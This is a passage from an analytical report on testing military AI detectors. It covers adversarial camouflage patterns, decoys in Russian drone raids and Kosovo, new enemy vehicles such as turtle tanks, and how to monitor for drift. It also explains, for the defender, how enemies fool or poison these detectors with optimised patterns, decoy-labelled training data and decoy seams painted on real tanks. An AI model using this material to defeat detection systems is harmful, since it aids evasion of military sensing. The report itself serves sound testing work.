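Such a fall in score does not always cause a miss. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 is missed if its score falls to a quarter of that, but at three-quarters it scores 0.68 and is still detected. The trial also produced more than 7,000 frames from only three cars, which is much less evidence than that many independent frames would provide.

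Woo and Lee's digital tests used a random pattern of the same size as a control. The detector's mean average precision was 56 with no pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the optimised one. They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation, but on this measure the random pattern alone produced about 36 of the 50 points lost. Optimisation has a larger role on their other measure, the fall in confidence, which was 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with the random one. Without the random pattern, a tester would have attributed the whole effect to optimisation.

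Computed patterns that resemble normal camouflage can be effective too. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes angular blotches in standard military colours, which the researchers applied digitally to people's clothing. Random blotches in the same colours left a detector with an average precision of 59 to 70, depending on the colours. Optimised ones reduced it to between 26 and 29. Across a range of current YOLO detectors, average precision fell by a mean of about 37 points, but by only 18 for one model and by 51 for another.

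The researchers did not test any real clothing. They found that repainting the same shapes in different colours removed most of the effect. Testers who print such a pattern in slightly wrong colours could therefore conclude that it is harmless when a better print would have worked.

Practical limits on the enemy matter just as much. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested computed patterns on cars in artificial aerial images. An unrestricted pattern hid about 96% of the cars that the detectors had previously found. A pattern that somebody could plausibly make from stickers, limited to 15-centimetre squares in five fixed colours and leaving the windows clear, hid only 13%.

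The gap between the unrestricted and practical patterns narrowed when the team used more realistic rendering software, so the earlier result is less reassuring for the defender than it looks. The unrestricted pattern hid 70% of the cars and the practical one 45%. Random squares in five colours, though without the clear windows, hid 20%. The practical pattern was more than three times as effective in the more realistic simulator as in the other, which is a strong reason to build it and film it outdoors.

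A trial that a paper calls "physical" may not involve full-sized vehicles. The physical trial in *CNCA* (2024) used two model Audis at one-twelfth scale. No public trial seems to have tested whether a current detector can find full-sized vehicles under real military nets from the heights and angles at which drones fly. An approver who needs that evidence will probably have to commission a trial.

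### Designing a trial

The simplest sound design treats the countermeasure as a test factor, meaning something the testers deliberately vary, with four levels.

| Level | Examples | Who prepares it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Truck in its usual paint | Ordinary crew | Baseline for the other levels |
| Standard | Military net hung according to the manual | Crew trained in the enemy's methods | Bare truck; same net with no truck under it |
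| Improvised | Branches, mud, hay, tarpaulins | Crew with local materials and a time limit | Bare truck; similar heap with no truck in it |
| Aimed at machine recognition | Stripes, printed patterns | Crew or engineer who knows how detectors work | Bare truck; random pattern in the same colours |

The crews should use materials the enemy has, in quantities it could supply. A captured net is better than a similar one from the testers' own stores, which may differ in colour, weave and heat signature. The crews should also have only as much time as the enemy would, since a crew with all afternoon will hide a truck better than one that has stopped for ten minutes. If intelligence staff don't know what the enemy uses, the testers can build several plausible versions and report each separately.

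The testers then combine each level with different ranges, viewing angles and sensors. Four levels, three ranges and three angles give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. At 20 passes each, the trial needs 720 passes. A daylight camera and a thermal camera can film the same pass, so the second sensor adds data without adding flights.

This design gives each countermeasure level 180 passes. If the detector misses 20% of the trucks at that level, the testers can estimate the miss rate to within about 6 percentage points. For a single combination, with only 20 passes, the margin is about 18 points. The averages are useful only if the countermeasure works similarly at every range and angle, and RAND's experience suggests that it often won't. A roof pattern may work at 30 metres but not at 100, and a net may hide a truck from above but leave its wheels visible from the side.

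Testers will look for the worst combination, but with so few passes, a combination can look bad by chance. If the true miss rate were 20% in all 36 combinations, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one would show a miss rate of 40% or more. Testers can correct for this by repeating the worst few combinations with new passes and estimating their miss rates from the new results alone.

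The passes also have to cover more than one example of each countermeasure. If the drone makes all 180 passes over one net, the result describes that net, including any mistake its crew made. A better test has ten crews hang one net each and the drone make 18 passes over each net. The testers can then see whether results differ widely between crews. If they do, adding crews will improve the estimate more than adding passes.

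Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rendered every scene twice, with and without the pattern, and kept the background, light and car positions the same. Field testers can do something similar by filming a bare truck, covering it without moving it and filming it again soon afterwards. Suppose they do this in 200 places (the figures are invented).

| | Found under net | Missed under net |
|---|---|---|
| Found when bare | 150 | 30 |
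| Missed when bare | 5 | 15 |

The detector misses 10% of the bare trucks and 22.5% of the netted ones, so the net raises the miss rate by 12.5 percentage points. Because each truck is compared with itself, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. If the testers had filmed the bare and netted trucks in unrelated places, the margin would have been about 7.1 points, and they would have needed about 330 trucks of each kind to bring it down to 5.5. Stein and colleagues had no such pairs, so some of the difference they measured may come from the photographs rather than the camouflage.

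Testers should score misses and false alarms separately, at the threshold the unit will use. A miss rate is a share of the real trucks, but there is no comparable total for false alarms, so the natural measure is the number per hour of flight or per square kilometre searched. The trial also needs ground without trucks, including nets with nothing beneath them, hay bales and farm machinery under tarpaulins. Otherwise, developers could improve the result on netted trucks by lowering the threshold, and the extra false alarms would go unnoticed until operators used the system in the field.

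Mean average precision is a poor substitute for these two numbers. It merges them into one score, which in many tests also reflects confusion between vehicle types. It also summarises performance over many thresholds, although an operator uses only one. It is convenient for comparing models in a laboratory, but an approver cannot use it to work out how many trucks will go undetected.

Sensors need testing together as well as separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining them, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar. But they also describe the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, in which two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify a woman walking with a bicycle. Two sensors that each miss 20% of netted trucks will both miss only 4% if their failures are unrelated, but up to 20% if they fail on the same trucks. Thick wet branches could well defeat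 an ordinary camera and a thermal one together, so testers should count joint failures rather than multiply the separate rates.

### What the results can support

A trial like this shows how the detector performs against the countermeasures the testers tried. In the paired example, the detector missed 22.5% of trucks under that kind of net, hung by those crews and seen from those positions. An approver can rely on this figure to the extent that the nets, crews and positions resemble the enemy's.

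The trial's overall miss rate depends on how often the testers chose to use each countermeasure, so it isn't the failure rate to expect in war. If a quarter of enemy trucks use nets, the detector in the example will miss about 13% overall, and if three-quarters do, it will miss about 19%. As with fog, the trial measures only the miss rate under each condition, and the approver has to estimate separately how common each condition will be.

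The results don't establish a worst case either. If the testers measure the miss rate for 12 improvised designs, and an enemy crew makes one more by the same methods and with the same skill, the chance that it will have a higher miss rate than all 12 is 1 in 13, or about 8%. If enemy crews make 50 such designs, the chance that at least one will beat the testers' best is 50/62, or about 81%. An enemy that can see which designs work will do better still.

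Adding more designs lowers the 81% only slowly, and the testers would need 450 of their own to bring it down to 10%. For a countermeasure as cheap as mud and branches, it is more realistic to report the worst result found, state how hard the testers looked, and allow for a worse one.

### Why decoys are a different problem

A camouflage net makes a tank harder to recognise, and anyone who knows where the tank is can tell when the detector fails to recognise it. When a detector labels a good inflatable copy "tank", the label matches what the image shows but still misleads the user.

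For this reason, accuracy on labelled images can't settle how well a system handles decoys. Suppose a detector reports a tank in every image of a test set containing 100 photographs of real tanks and 100 of excellent copies. If the people who labelled the images judged them by eye, they would have written "tank" 200 times, and the detector would score 100%. If they knew which tanks were real, half of the same reports would be false. Only labels that record which tanks are real are relevant to deciding whether to fire a missile.

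### Decoys in the drone raids on Ukraine

Russian raids on Ukraine are a large and well-documented example, though defenders there must recognise aircraft rather than vehicles. Russia sends cheap decoys alongside its Shahed attack drones to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. One type, the Parodiya, is made of plywood and carries a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo and makes the small aircraft look like a Shahed on radar, according to Ukrainian News' *Russian armed forces launch about 50% of false targets*. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can’t stop them all* adds that the decoys also look and sound like Shaheds.

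Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in February 2025 that decoys made up half the drones in most Russian raids (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). UNN reported that only about 300 of the 728 drones Russia launched one night in July were Shaheds, which would make the decoys' share nearly 60%. Ihnat said about half of the 810 drones launched in a September raid were decoys (RBC-Ukraine). By October he was putting the share at about 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

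The share of decoys then changed little. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that month were attack drones, which leaves 40% as decoys. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung used air force reports to put the share at 38% for the same month. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35% to 40% for large raids in 2026. All these figures depend on someone having sorted decoys from Shaheds, which a recognition system would also have to do.

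Cost alone does not explain the share of decoys. Frontliner puts the price of a Gerbera, another common decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000, and that of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. Russia could therefore buy about 17 to 35 decoys for the price of one Shahed, yet it sends fewer decoys than Shaheds. An approver who assumed that the enemy would send as many decoys as it could afford would have greatly overestimated their share.

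Some decoys are also dangerous. Ihnat said that Gerberas can carry up to 5 kilograms of explosive and that Russia also uses them for reconnaissance. Even when a system correctly identifies a Gerbera, the air defence crew doesn't yet know whether they can safely ignore it.

### Scoring a system against decoys

The user needs to know what share of the objects reported as real are real. Let *r* be the share of real weapons among everything that arrives, *d* the share of real weapons that the system reports as real, and *e* the share of decoys that it also reports as real. Then

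share of reports that are correct = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*e*).

If 60% of the drones are real and the system reports every drone as real, 60% of its reports are correct. This requires no ability to recognise decoys, so a useful system has to beat 60%. If a better system reports 95% of the real drones and only 30% of the decoys as real, about 83% of those reports are correct, but it misses one real drone in twenty.

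Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the defenders would do with the information. If a drone that gets through causes damage *H* on average, and a shot that always hits costs *c*, shooting makes sense when the probability that the drone is real exceeds *c*/*H*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the damage is $500,000 and a small interceptor drone costs $5,000. The defenders should then shoot at anything with more than a 1% chance of being real, and hardly any recognition system would be reliable enough to justify holding fire. If their only weapon is a $200,000 missile, they should hold fire when the chance is below 40%, and a system that can pick out likely decoys becomes valuable.

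The test report therefore has to give the two error rates separately. Testers can present real weapons and decoys in whatever numbers give precise estimates of *d* and *e*, and then calculate the share of correct reports for several values of *r*. In the example, the share falls from 83% to 68% if the enemy raises the proportion of decoys from 40% to 60%, even though the system performs as it did in the test.

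Decoys should also vary in which features they copy. An inflatable tank may copy only the shape, while a better one also gives off heat or returns a realistic radar echo, and a few can move. Testers can record which of these features each decoy has and test it against each sensor alone and all of them together. A daylight camera can't distinguish a real tank from a perfect visual copy, however much training the software receives. If that is the only sensor, *e* will be about as high as *d*, and the approver has to decide whether the system is acceptable with that limitation.

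Published combat statistics rarely permit such an analysis. According to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the last full week of November 2026, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds. By the official count, which combines ordinary Shaheds and decoys, Ukraine stopped 91% of that group. If half the group were decoys, Ukraine could have stopped 91% of each kind, or every decoy and only 82% of the Shaheds.

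### The strike counts in Kosovo

The same difficulty arose before anyone used neural networks for targeting. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences. Serbian troops put out decoys, including guns made from logs on old truck wheels and a false bridge made of plastic sheeting. After the campaign, the Pentagon estimated that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars.

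In September 1999 NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, gave revised figures of 93 tanks, 153 personnel carriers and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter had found 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces destroyed. The Pentagon defended the higher figures, which analysts had compiled by checking pilots' reports against evidence such as cockpit video and satellite images.

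Both methods were biased. The investigators could count only what remained, and Serbian troops had had a chance to remove damaged vehicles. The analysts relied heavily on aerial photographs, in which a hit on a good decoy looks much like a hit on a tank. The gap between 14 and 93 therefore doesn't measure how many decoys NATO hit, and the two sides never agreed on a figure.

Mislabeled decoys are easy to avoid on a test range because the testers know which tanks they inflated. They are harder to avoid in combat video, where the labels usually come from analysts who looked at the same pictures. If a decoy fooled the analyst, it is labeled as a tank. The detector then learns to call such decoys tanks, and if the test labels contain the same mistake, its accuracy score goes up.

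## New enemy equipment and tactics: preparing for and noticing what no test contained

Testers can use inflatable decoy tanks and camouflage nets because they know that armies use both, but they can't film a vehicle that the enemy hasn't built yet or has kept hidden. Tests therefore can't support either the claim about natural variation or the claim about deliberate attack when the enemy's equipment or tactics are new.

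If a random sample of 300 vehicles contains none of a certain type, the natural claim can put that type's share of the traffic below about 1%, but this limit holds only until the enemy builds more of them. The sample also can't show how the detector will respond to that type. The adversarial claim can't cover an action that nobody has thought to list. An approver could widen the set of enemy actions to "any vehicle the enemy might build", but no test team could search that whole set.

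### Turtle tanks, motorcycles and hidden radar settings

In April 2024 a Ukrainian drone filmed a Russian tank that looked like a moving shed. A steel roof covered the whole vehicle and half the length of its gun. Puzzled drone operators circulated a screenshot, and even the type of tank underneath was unclear, according to UAS Vision's *Turtle Tank*.

Russian crews made the shells of these "turtle tanks" from sheet metal and other available materials. The shells protected the tanks from small explosive drones while they broke through minefields, and some tanks also carried jammers, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Turtle Tank*. More designs soon appeared. *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?*, also from The Armourer's Bench, describes a vehicle in footage from mid-May that had a layer of tyres under a metal cage, as well as camouflage.

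A shell hides a tank's turret and most of its hull, and a detector trained on ordinary tanks would probably rely on both. A vehicle designed to survive explosions could therefore escape recognition, even though nobody seems to have built the shells to fool software. No public test seems to have measured this effect.

The motorcycles that Russian troops rode near Hulyaipole create a different difficulty, because the vehicle is familiar and only its use in attacks is new. Public image collections contain thousands of motorcycles, and many detectors can already recognise one. But developers who wanted to find armoured vehicles might have left motorcycles off the detector's list of targets, and adding them would make the software also flag civilians riding motorcycles near the front.

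Armed forces also have settings for radars, radios and similar equipment that they avoid using in peacetime so that opponents can't record them. These settings, called wartime reserve modes, can include unusual frequencies or pulse patterns. Software that identifies radars learns the frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing of each type from intercepted signals. If a radar changes all three on the first day of a war, the software has no matching example.

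Collecting more signals beforehand won't solve this, because the enemy hides the mode for as long as anyone is collecting. Engineers can still estimate some of the mode's limits from the hardware. An antenna works well only over a certain band of frequencies, and a transmitter has a maximum power, so testers can generate artificial signals across the range that the hardware could plausibly produce.

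### Forecasts from intelligence

Metal cages first appeared on tanks shortly before the Russian invasion of February 2022, and The War Zone's *Bizarre turtle tank appears in Ukraine with shell covering it nearly completely* described the turtle tank's shell as the extreme form of that idea. An analyst in 2023 could have extended the trend and asked for a test against larger cages. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and the trend did not indicate when a crew would cover a whole tank.

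It was also uncertain how long the new design would last. The Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks* judged the design very specific to this war and unlikely to appear in others, and suggested possible successors, including uncrewed vehicles that clear minefields and crewed ones with better camouflage and drone defences. An approver can use such a list even if half of it is wrong, because testers can build cheap mock-ups of each item and film them.

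Forecasts tend to stay close to what analysts have already observed. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, described standard intelligence assessments as "relatively straightforward and limited extrapolations of what had actually been seen". It contrasted them with those of a 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld. The commission examined the same data as the intelligence agencies but considered other routes an adversary might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat.

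The Defense Science Board returned to the problem in *Enhancing Adaptability of U.S. Military Forces* (2011), which argued that nimble opponents who can buy technology on the world market are very hard to spy on, so preparing for them depends more on thinking than on observation. The motorcycle assaults support this view, because an analyst with a perfect inventory of Russian equipment would have known about the motorcycles and could still have failed to predict the attacks.

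### Testing on vehicle types the model has never seen

Testers can't obtain future vehicles, but they can test a model on an existing type it has never seen. In a withheld-class test, developers remove every image of one vehicle type from the training data, train the model on the rest and then show it the missing type. They can repeat this for each type.

The result should show how the model responded to the strange vehicle, because an average accuracy score wouldn't. The model may still draw a box round the vehicle and label it a tank, which is often good enough for an operator, or it may draw the box and mark the vehicle as unfamiliar. It may also miss the vehicle entirely or label it a school bus with high confidence.

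In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) trained computer-vision models without some types of bird, car and aircraft. Models that classified familiar types better were generally also better at recognising that a type was unfamiliar, but withheld types that closely resembled familiar ones were harder to pick out. A detector that reliably flags a turtle tank as unfamiliar may therefore miss a new missile launcher built on an ordinary lorry.

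The US Navy uses software from Domino Data Lab to train mine-hunting models. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026), a Domino executive describes underwater drones that were trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and suddenly have to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He says the company's software could get them ready in a week rather than a year. Testing the drones on several known mine types withheld from their training would give the Navy some idea of how many mines they would miss during that week.

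The number of types limits what such a test can show. Suppose developers withhold ten vehicle types in turn, and the model fails badly on three of them. The best estimate is that it will fail on 30% of new types, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Thousands more images of the same ten types would hardly narrow it. The interval is also valid only if future types resemble a random selection of present ones, which is doubtful when an enemy designs them.

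Testers also need to check that the model wasn't trained on images of the withheld type. Developers usually start with a network that others have already trained on millions of public images, which may well include tanks. Removing the T-72 from the military images doesn't remove it from those public ones. A withheld T-72 is also an easier test for a model trained on a close relative, such as the T-80, than a vehicle that looks like a shed with a gun would be.

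### Building threats from scrap and public information

A red team can test inventions that no army has used yet. The best-documented example is the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, which the American missile defence organisation set up after a 1992 review by the Defense Science Board. The reviewers worried that the organisation was neglecting simple countermeasures.

According to the board's 2003 report, each mission brought together about half a dozen young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees. They had no special knowledge of missile defence and received no classified information about the American system. The organisers gave them a problem, and they designed countermeasures and often built them, using commercial software, ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics. By 2003 the programme had completed more than a dozen missions, and several devices, some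 at reduced scale, had flown in tests.

A similar programme for space systems began in 1999. Teams of four young officers spent four months looking for weaknesses using what they could learn on the internet, in a public library or by telephone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Checking Open Source Threats to Space*. The organisers used a new team each time, and one organiser told DefenceTalk that this prevented "mirror imaging", the habit among professional analysts of assuming that an enemy will act as they would. New people don't remove the problem entirely, since young American engineers may also expect an enemy to act as they would.

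These programmes found that novices could make working devices from ordinary parts, but in 2003 the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the hands-on programme had had much effect on missile defence. The Board also noted that developers paid much more attention to the threats intelligence agencies had given them to design against than to those red teams had invented for evaluation. An approver who commissions a red team should therefore decide beforehand which results would delay or restrict approval.

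A more basic objection is that a clever device in a workshop may be a poor guide to what an enemy can put into service. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes how slowly even the great powers progressed. In 1967, after years of work, the only American missiles with dedicated countermeasures were the Titan IIs. Soviet engineers tried three devices against their own experimental defence in 1961. According to the defence's chief designer, its operators could pick out the inflatable decoys, a second device failed to open, and a change in the radar's pulses defeated the jammer. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the institute that made the devices judged them much more favourably.

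The objection has less force for vehicles. A decoy warhead has to survive a launch, open in space and move like the real thing, whereas a welder can build a metal shell around a tank. A few mechanics with a truck, a scrapyard and a month could act as the red team for a truck detector. They would have the same means as the Russian crews, so if they built a device that fooled the detector, that would be good evidence that an enemy could build it too.

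Organisers also have to let the red team win. The board's 2003 report discusses Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game that its planners described as an experiment with some free play for the opposing side. The board judged it more of a demonstration, because the planners arranged events in a way that ruled out free play.

### Recognising one strange object

No amount of preparation will prevent every surprise. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) observed that people learn a great deal about a system's performance only after formal testing ends, and called for continuous testing and continuous assessment of enemy capabilities.

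At present, people do much of the work of noticing new equipment and tactics. The operators who saw the first turtle tank knew at once that it was odd. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still needed operators for tasks such as identifying a target. But the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that AI will soon take on more of this work as drones multiply. If that happens, fewer people will watch each video, and software will have to flag more of the surprises.

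Novelty detection means deciding whether a single input is unlike the training data. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final steps calculate the scores from them. Images of similar objects usually have similar features. A simple novelty detector stores the features of the training images, measures the distance from a new contact's features to the nearest stored ones, and flags the contact if that distance exceeds a threshold.

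The novelty detector has to examine weak candidates as well as the contacts the main detector reports. Otherwise it never receives a striped truck that scores below the main threshold.

Even an accurate novelty detector produces mostly false alarms when new objects are rare. Suppose that 1 contact in 200 is new, and that the software flags 95% of new contacts and 5% of familiar ones. Of 100,000 contacts, 500 are new and 99,500 are familiar. The software flags 475 of the new ones and 4,975 of the familiar ones, so the share of flags that are real is

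475 / (475 + 4,975) ≈ 8.7%.

About eleven in twelve flags are false. For half of them to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of familiar contacts instead of 5%.

An enemy can lower the figure further by making the new object resemble a familiar one, as Chinese doctrine recommends. The table shows the effect if the software still flags 5% of familiar contacts.

| Share of new contacts flagged | New contacts flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
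|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 475 | 5,450 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 250 | 5,225 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 100 | 5,075 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 25 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

In the last row a flag provides no information, because new contacts are just as common among flagged contacts as among all contacts. The approver can't be sure which row applies. Engineers can measure the false alarms on familiar vehicles, but they must estimate the 95% from withheld types, and no enemy chose those types to look like something else.

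The low share of real flags matters more for some uses than for others. It would be a serious mistake to let a drone treat every flagged object as a new enemy weapon. But an analyst who only wants to discover that something new exists can do well with the same software. If the analyst looks at 50 flags at random, the chance of finding at least one new object is about 99%. With 50 contacts chosen at random from all those the drones saw, the chance would be about 22%. (If the enemy's imitation is good enough for the third row, the chance with 50 flags falls to about 63%.)

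Software can also help by grouping similar flags. Forty images of turtle tanks will tend to resemble each other, while false alarms have many different causes, such as a shadow or a dirty lens.

### Noticing a gradual change

A novelty detector could miss motorcycle assaults completely because each image shows a familiar object, but the assaults would change the proportion of motorcycles among the contacts. Drift monitoring looks for such changes by comparing a fielded system's inputs and outputs over a period with those from testing. Engineers can track the mix of vehicle types, the average score, the number of contacts per flight or the share that the novelty detector flags.

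A monitor's alarm threshold needs a margin for chance variation. Suppose the drones make 2,000 contacts a week and the novelty detector flags 5% of them when nothing new is present. That averages 100 flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 10. If engineers set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, it goes off at about 130 flags.

When 1 contact in 200 is new, the expected number rises only to 109, so the alarm will rarely go off in any given week. The alarm has an even chance of going off only when about 1 contact in 60 is new. Engineers can detect a smaller change by adding up the excess over many weeks, but at 1 in 200 the total excess takes about eleven weeks to reach three standard deviations. They also have to widen the margin because contacts from one convoy aren't independent.

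Wartime reserve modes would probably set off such an alarm within hours, because many unfamiliar signals would arrive together. But the war would have started by then, and the software would be failing when its users needed it most.

A rise in missed vehicles is the most important change and the hardest to monitor. If the detector starts missing trucks, its output contains no record of them, so somebody has to look at the original video. Suppose it misses 60% of a new type of vehicle that makes up 1% of the traffic. Those misses are 0.6% of all vehicles, so by the rule of three, people would have to find about 500 vehicles by eye to have a 95% chance of catching even one miss. This may be why Zhang and colleagues gave no fixed time for noticing an attack on an AI system in their RAND report. They called the time "highly variable" and dependent on luck, statistical alerts and how often people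 make spot checks.

### Telling drift from attack

When an alarm goes off, somebody will ask whether the world has changed or the enemy is attacking the model. Three signs can help answer that question, though each can also appear without an attack.

One clue is timing, because an attack might begin soon after the enemy captures a drone, or soon after a model's release if the enemy has corrupted its training data. Suppose a unit receives a new model every eight weeks, and the engineers become suspicious when errors rise within two weeks of a release. A natural change has a 25% chance of falling in that period. If 60% of attacks do so, and attacks cause a fifth of all rises in errors (both figures are invented), the timing increases the probability of an attack from 20% to 37.5%. If the unit updates its model every week, every rise comes within two weeks of a release, so the timing no longer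 helps distinguish an attack from a natural change.

The engineers should also rule out a faulty update. They can run the old and new models on recordings from before and after the release. If the new model does worse than the old one even on the old recordings, the fault is probably in the model or its training data. If both models do worse only on the new recordings, something outside the models has changed.

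Errors that cluster around particular enemy units are also suspicious, because a new countermeasure may start with one brigade and spread to its neighbours, whereas autumn mud affects everyone on the same road. But clustering can also occur because a brigade has received a new model of truck or is fighting in the only forest in the area.

The third sign is that the errors all favour the enemy. This is weak evidence by itself, because every missed enemy truck favours the enemy, even one missed in ordinary fog. It is more informative to check whether the detector also misses civilian vehicles in the same video. If it starts to miss military trucks but still finds farm lorries on the same roads, the cause is more likely a change to the military trucks than fog. The crews may still have made that change for a reason other than fooling the detector, as with the turtle tanks.

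In RAND's report, Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data into several parts, training a separate model on each and keeping all but one in reserve. If an enemy steals the model in use, the defender replaces it with another. Engineers could adapt this idea into a further check by running a reserve model on the suspicious video too. An attack tailored to the model in use should harm the reserve model less, while a natural change should harm both about equally. The difference may be small, however, because RAND's attacks did nearly as much damage when designed without access to the model. Splitting the data also makes every model weaker.

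Computer scientists have studied part of this problem as adversarial concept drift, a change in the data that an opponent causes to degrade a model. *Handling adversarial concept drift in streaming data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) divides the features between two models. One makes the predictions, and the other stays hidden as a check. An attacker who learns to evade the first model tends to change only the features it uses, so the two models begin to disagree. In simulated attacks, this disagreement revealed the drift, and the system recovered using labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

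For a drone, the prediction might come from a daylight camera and the check from a thermal one. Stripes would probably make the two disagree, while dense fog might make both unreliable. A truck with a cold engine would also make them disagree, so the method would narrow the possible causes but not prove an attack.

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) examined attackers who feed a system false data so that it registers a change that never happened and retrains on that data. They found that existing drift detectors could not distinguish this from a real change, and designed one that resisted it better in computer experiments. Their attacks altered data streams directly, which is easier to simulate than an army moving real vehicles.

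The alarm alone can't settle the question, because different causes can produce the same change in the data. The decisive evidence will usually come from other sources, such as a captured vehicle, an intercepted order or, as with the striped trucks, the enemy's own bloggers.

Staff also need practice at considering both explanations. When the Defense Science Board reviewed eleven large American exercises for its 2011 report, it found that only one was truly designed to include operating with degraded systems. Organisers usually announced a failure on a card, so participants did not have to work out that something was wrong. According to the board, such exercises could not teach people to identify events such as unexpected enemy tactics or widespread outages that appear to have natural causes.

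Commanders can send more video to human analysts or stop relying on the detector for the affected vehicles before they know why it is failing. The cause matters more for the repair, since a detector retrained to handle mud will probably stay accurate longer than one retrained to handle a disguise.

### How quickly a repair can arrive

To repair the model, people have to notice the problem, collect and label new images, retrain it, test it again, approve it and install it. They may also have to teach its users what has changed.

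Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developing a fix would take days to weeks, installing new software would take hours, and training personnel would take weeks. They drew on the history of radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment. The side that was faster to recognise the defeat, withdraw the compromised equipment and supply a replacement had the advantage.

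Later evidence broadly supports the estimate for developing a fix, though it shows that some organisations were once much slower. Stone reported that the US Navy used to need up to six months to update its mine-hunting models for unfamiliar mines, and that Domino said it had cut this to days. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the same two figures, according to Verdict. In Ukraine, developers prefer small models trained on small data sets, partly because they can retrain them quickly, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Navy figures cover the time it takes to update a model, but not the time it takes to notice that a mine is new.

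RAND's estimate of weeks for people may still be reasonable, although the same CSIS study found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. That is only the time needed to learn the controls. Learning when to distrust the software could well take longer, especially if the software changes every week.

The enemy also adapts quickly. CEPA, a research organisation, describes an innovation cycle of months, or sometimes weeks, at the Ukrainian front. Suppose the enemy introduces a new disguise every *T* days and the complete repair takes *L* days. If *L* is less than *T*, the detector is out of date for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. If *L* is greater, the detector is always out of date.

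For example, a team might need 10 days to notice a disguise, 5 to collect and label images, 1 to retrain, 7 to test and approve, and 1 to install the new model, for a total of 24 days. Against an enemy who changes disguise every 30 days, the detector is out of date 80% of the time. Retraining in an hour would save only one day, while halving the time to notice would save five and cut that share to about 63%. Once retraining takes only days, speeding it up further matters less than spot checks and quick approval.

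A repair for one condition can make the detector worse on another, as with Stein and colleagues' camouflage training. The retest therefore has to run the new model on the old test set as well as on the new condition.

Testers may also have very few examples of the new condition. If they can obtain independent film of only 12 turtle tanks, they should keep that film out of training. Even if the new model finds all 12, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 22%. An approver could reasonably accept this for a system that only suggests where an analyst might look, but refuse it for one that a unit relies on to stop an armoured attack.

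### Decoys in the retraining data

Fast retraining also gives the enemy a way to influence the model, because the new training images come largely from combat. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that companies can train models on millions of annotated frames from real sorties. These frames are valuable because they show the enemy's current equipment, but they also show its current decoys, and nobody on the ground may have checked which objects are real.

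Suppose a week's video contains 1,000 images of apparent tanks, of which 600 are real and 400 are decoys. If the annotators mistake 30% of the decoys for real tanks, they will label 720 images "tank", and 120 of those labels, or one in six, will be wrong. Test images from the same batch would have the same labeling errors. Using the current model to suggest labels makes the problem worse, because hurried annotators may accept its errors and feed them into the next version.

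The enemy might not intend any of this. But Defense One describes Chinese military writings on feeding corrupted data to an opponent's AI, and Probasco (2026) warns in *The Data Is the Target* that data corruption could become a military strategy. An army can corrupt data using decoys without access to its opponent's computers, because the opponent's drones will collect the false examples.

An enemy can also disguise real weapons as decoys. Missile engineers call this antisimulation, and they distinguish it from imitation, in which a decoy is made to resemble a warhead. Suppose annotators notice that the enemy's inflatable tanks have a visible seam, and developers train the model to dismiss tanks with seams. Every label was correct, but the enemy can now exploit the model's rule by painting seams on real tanks, which costs less than building new decoys.

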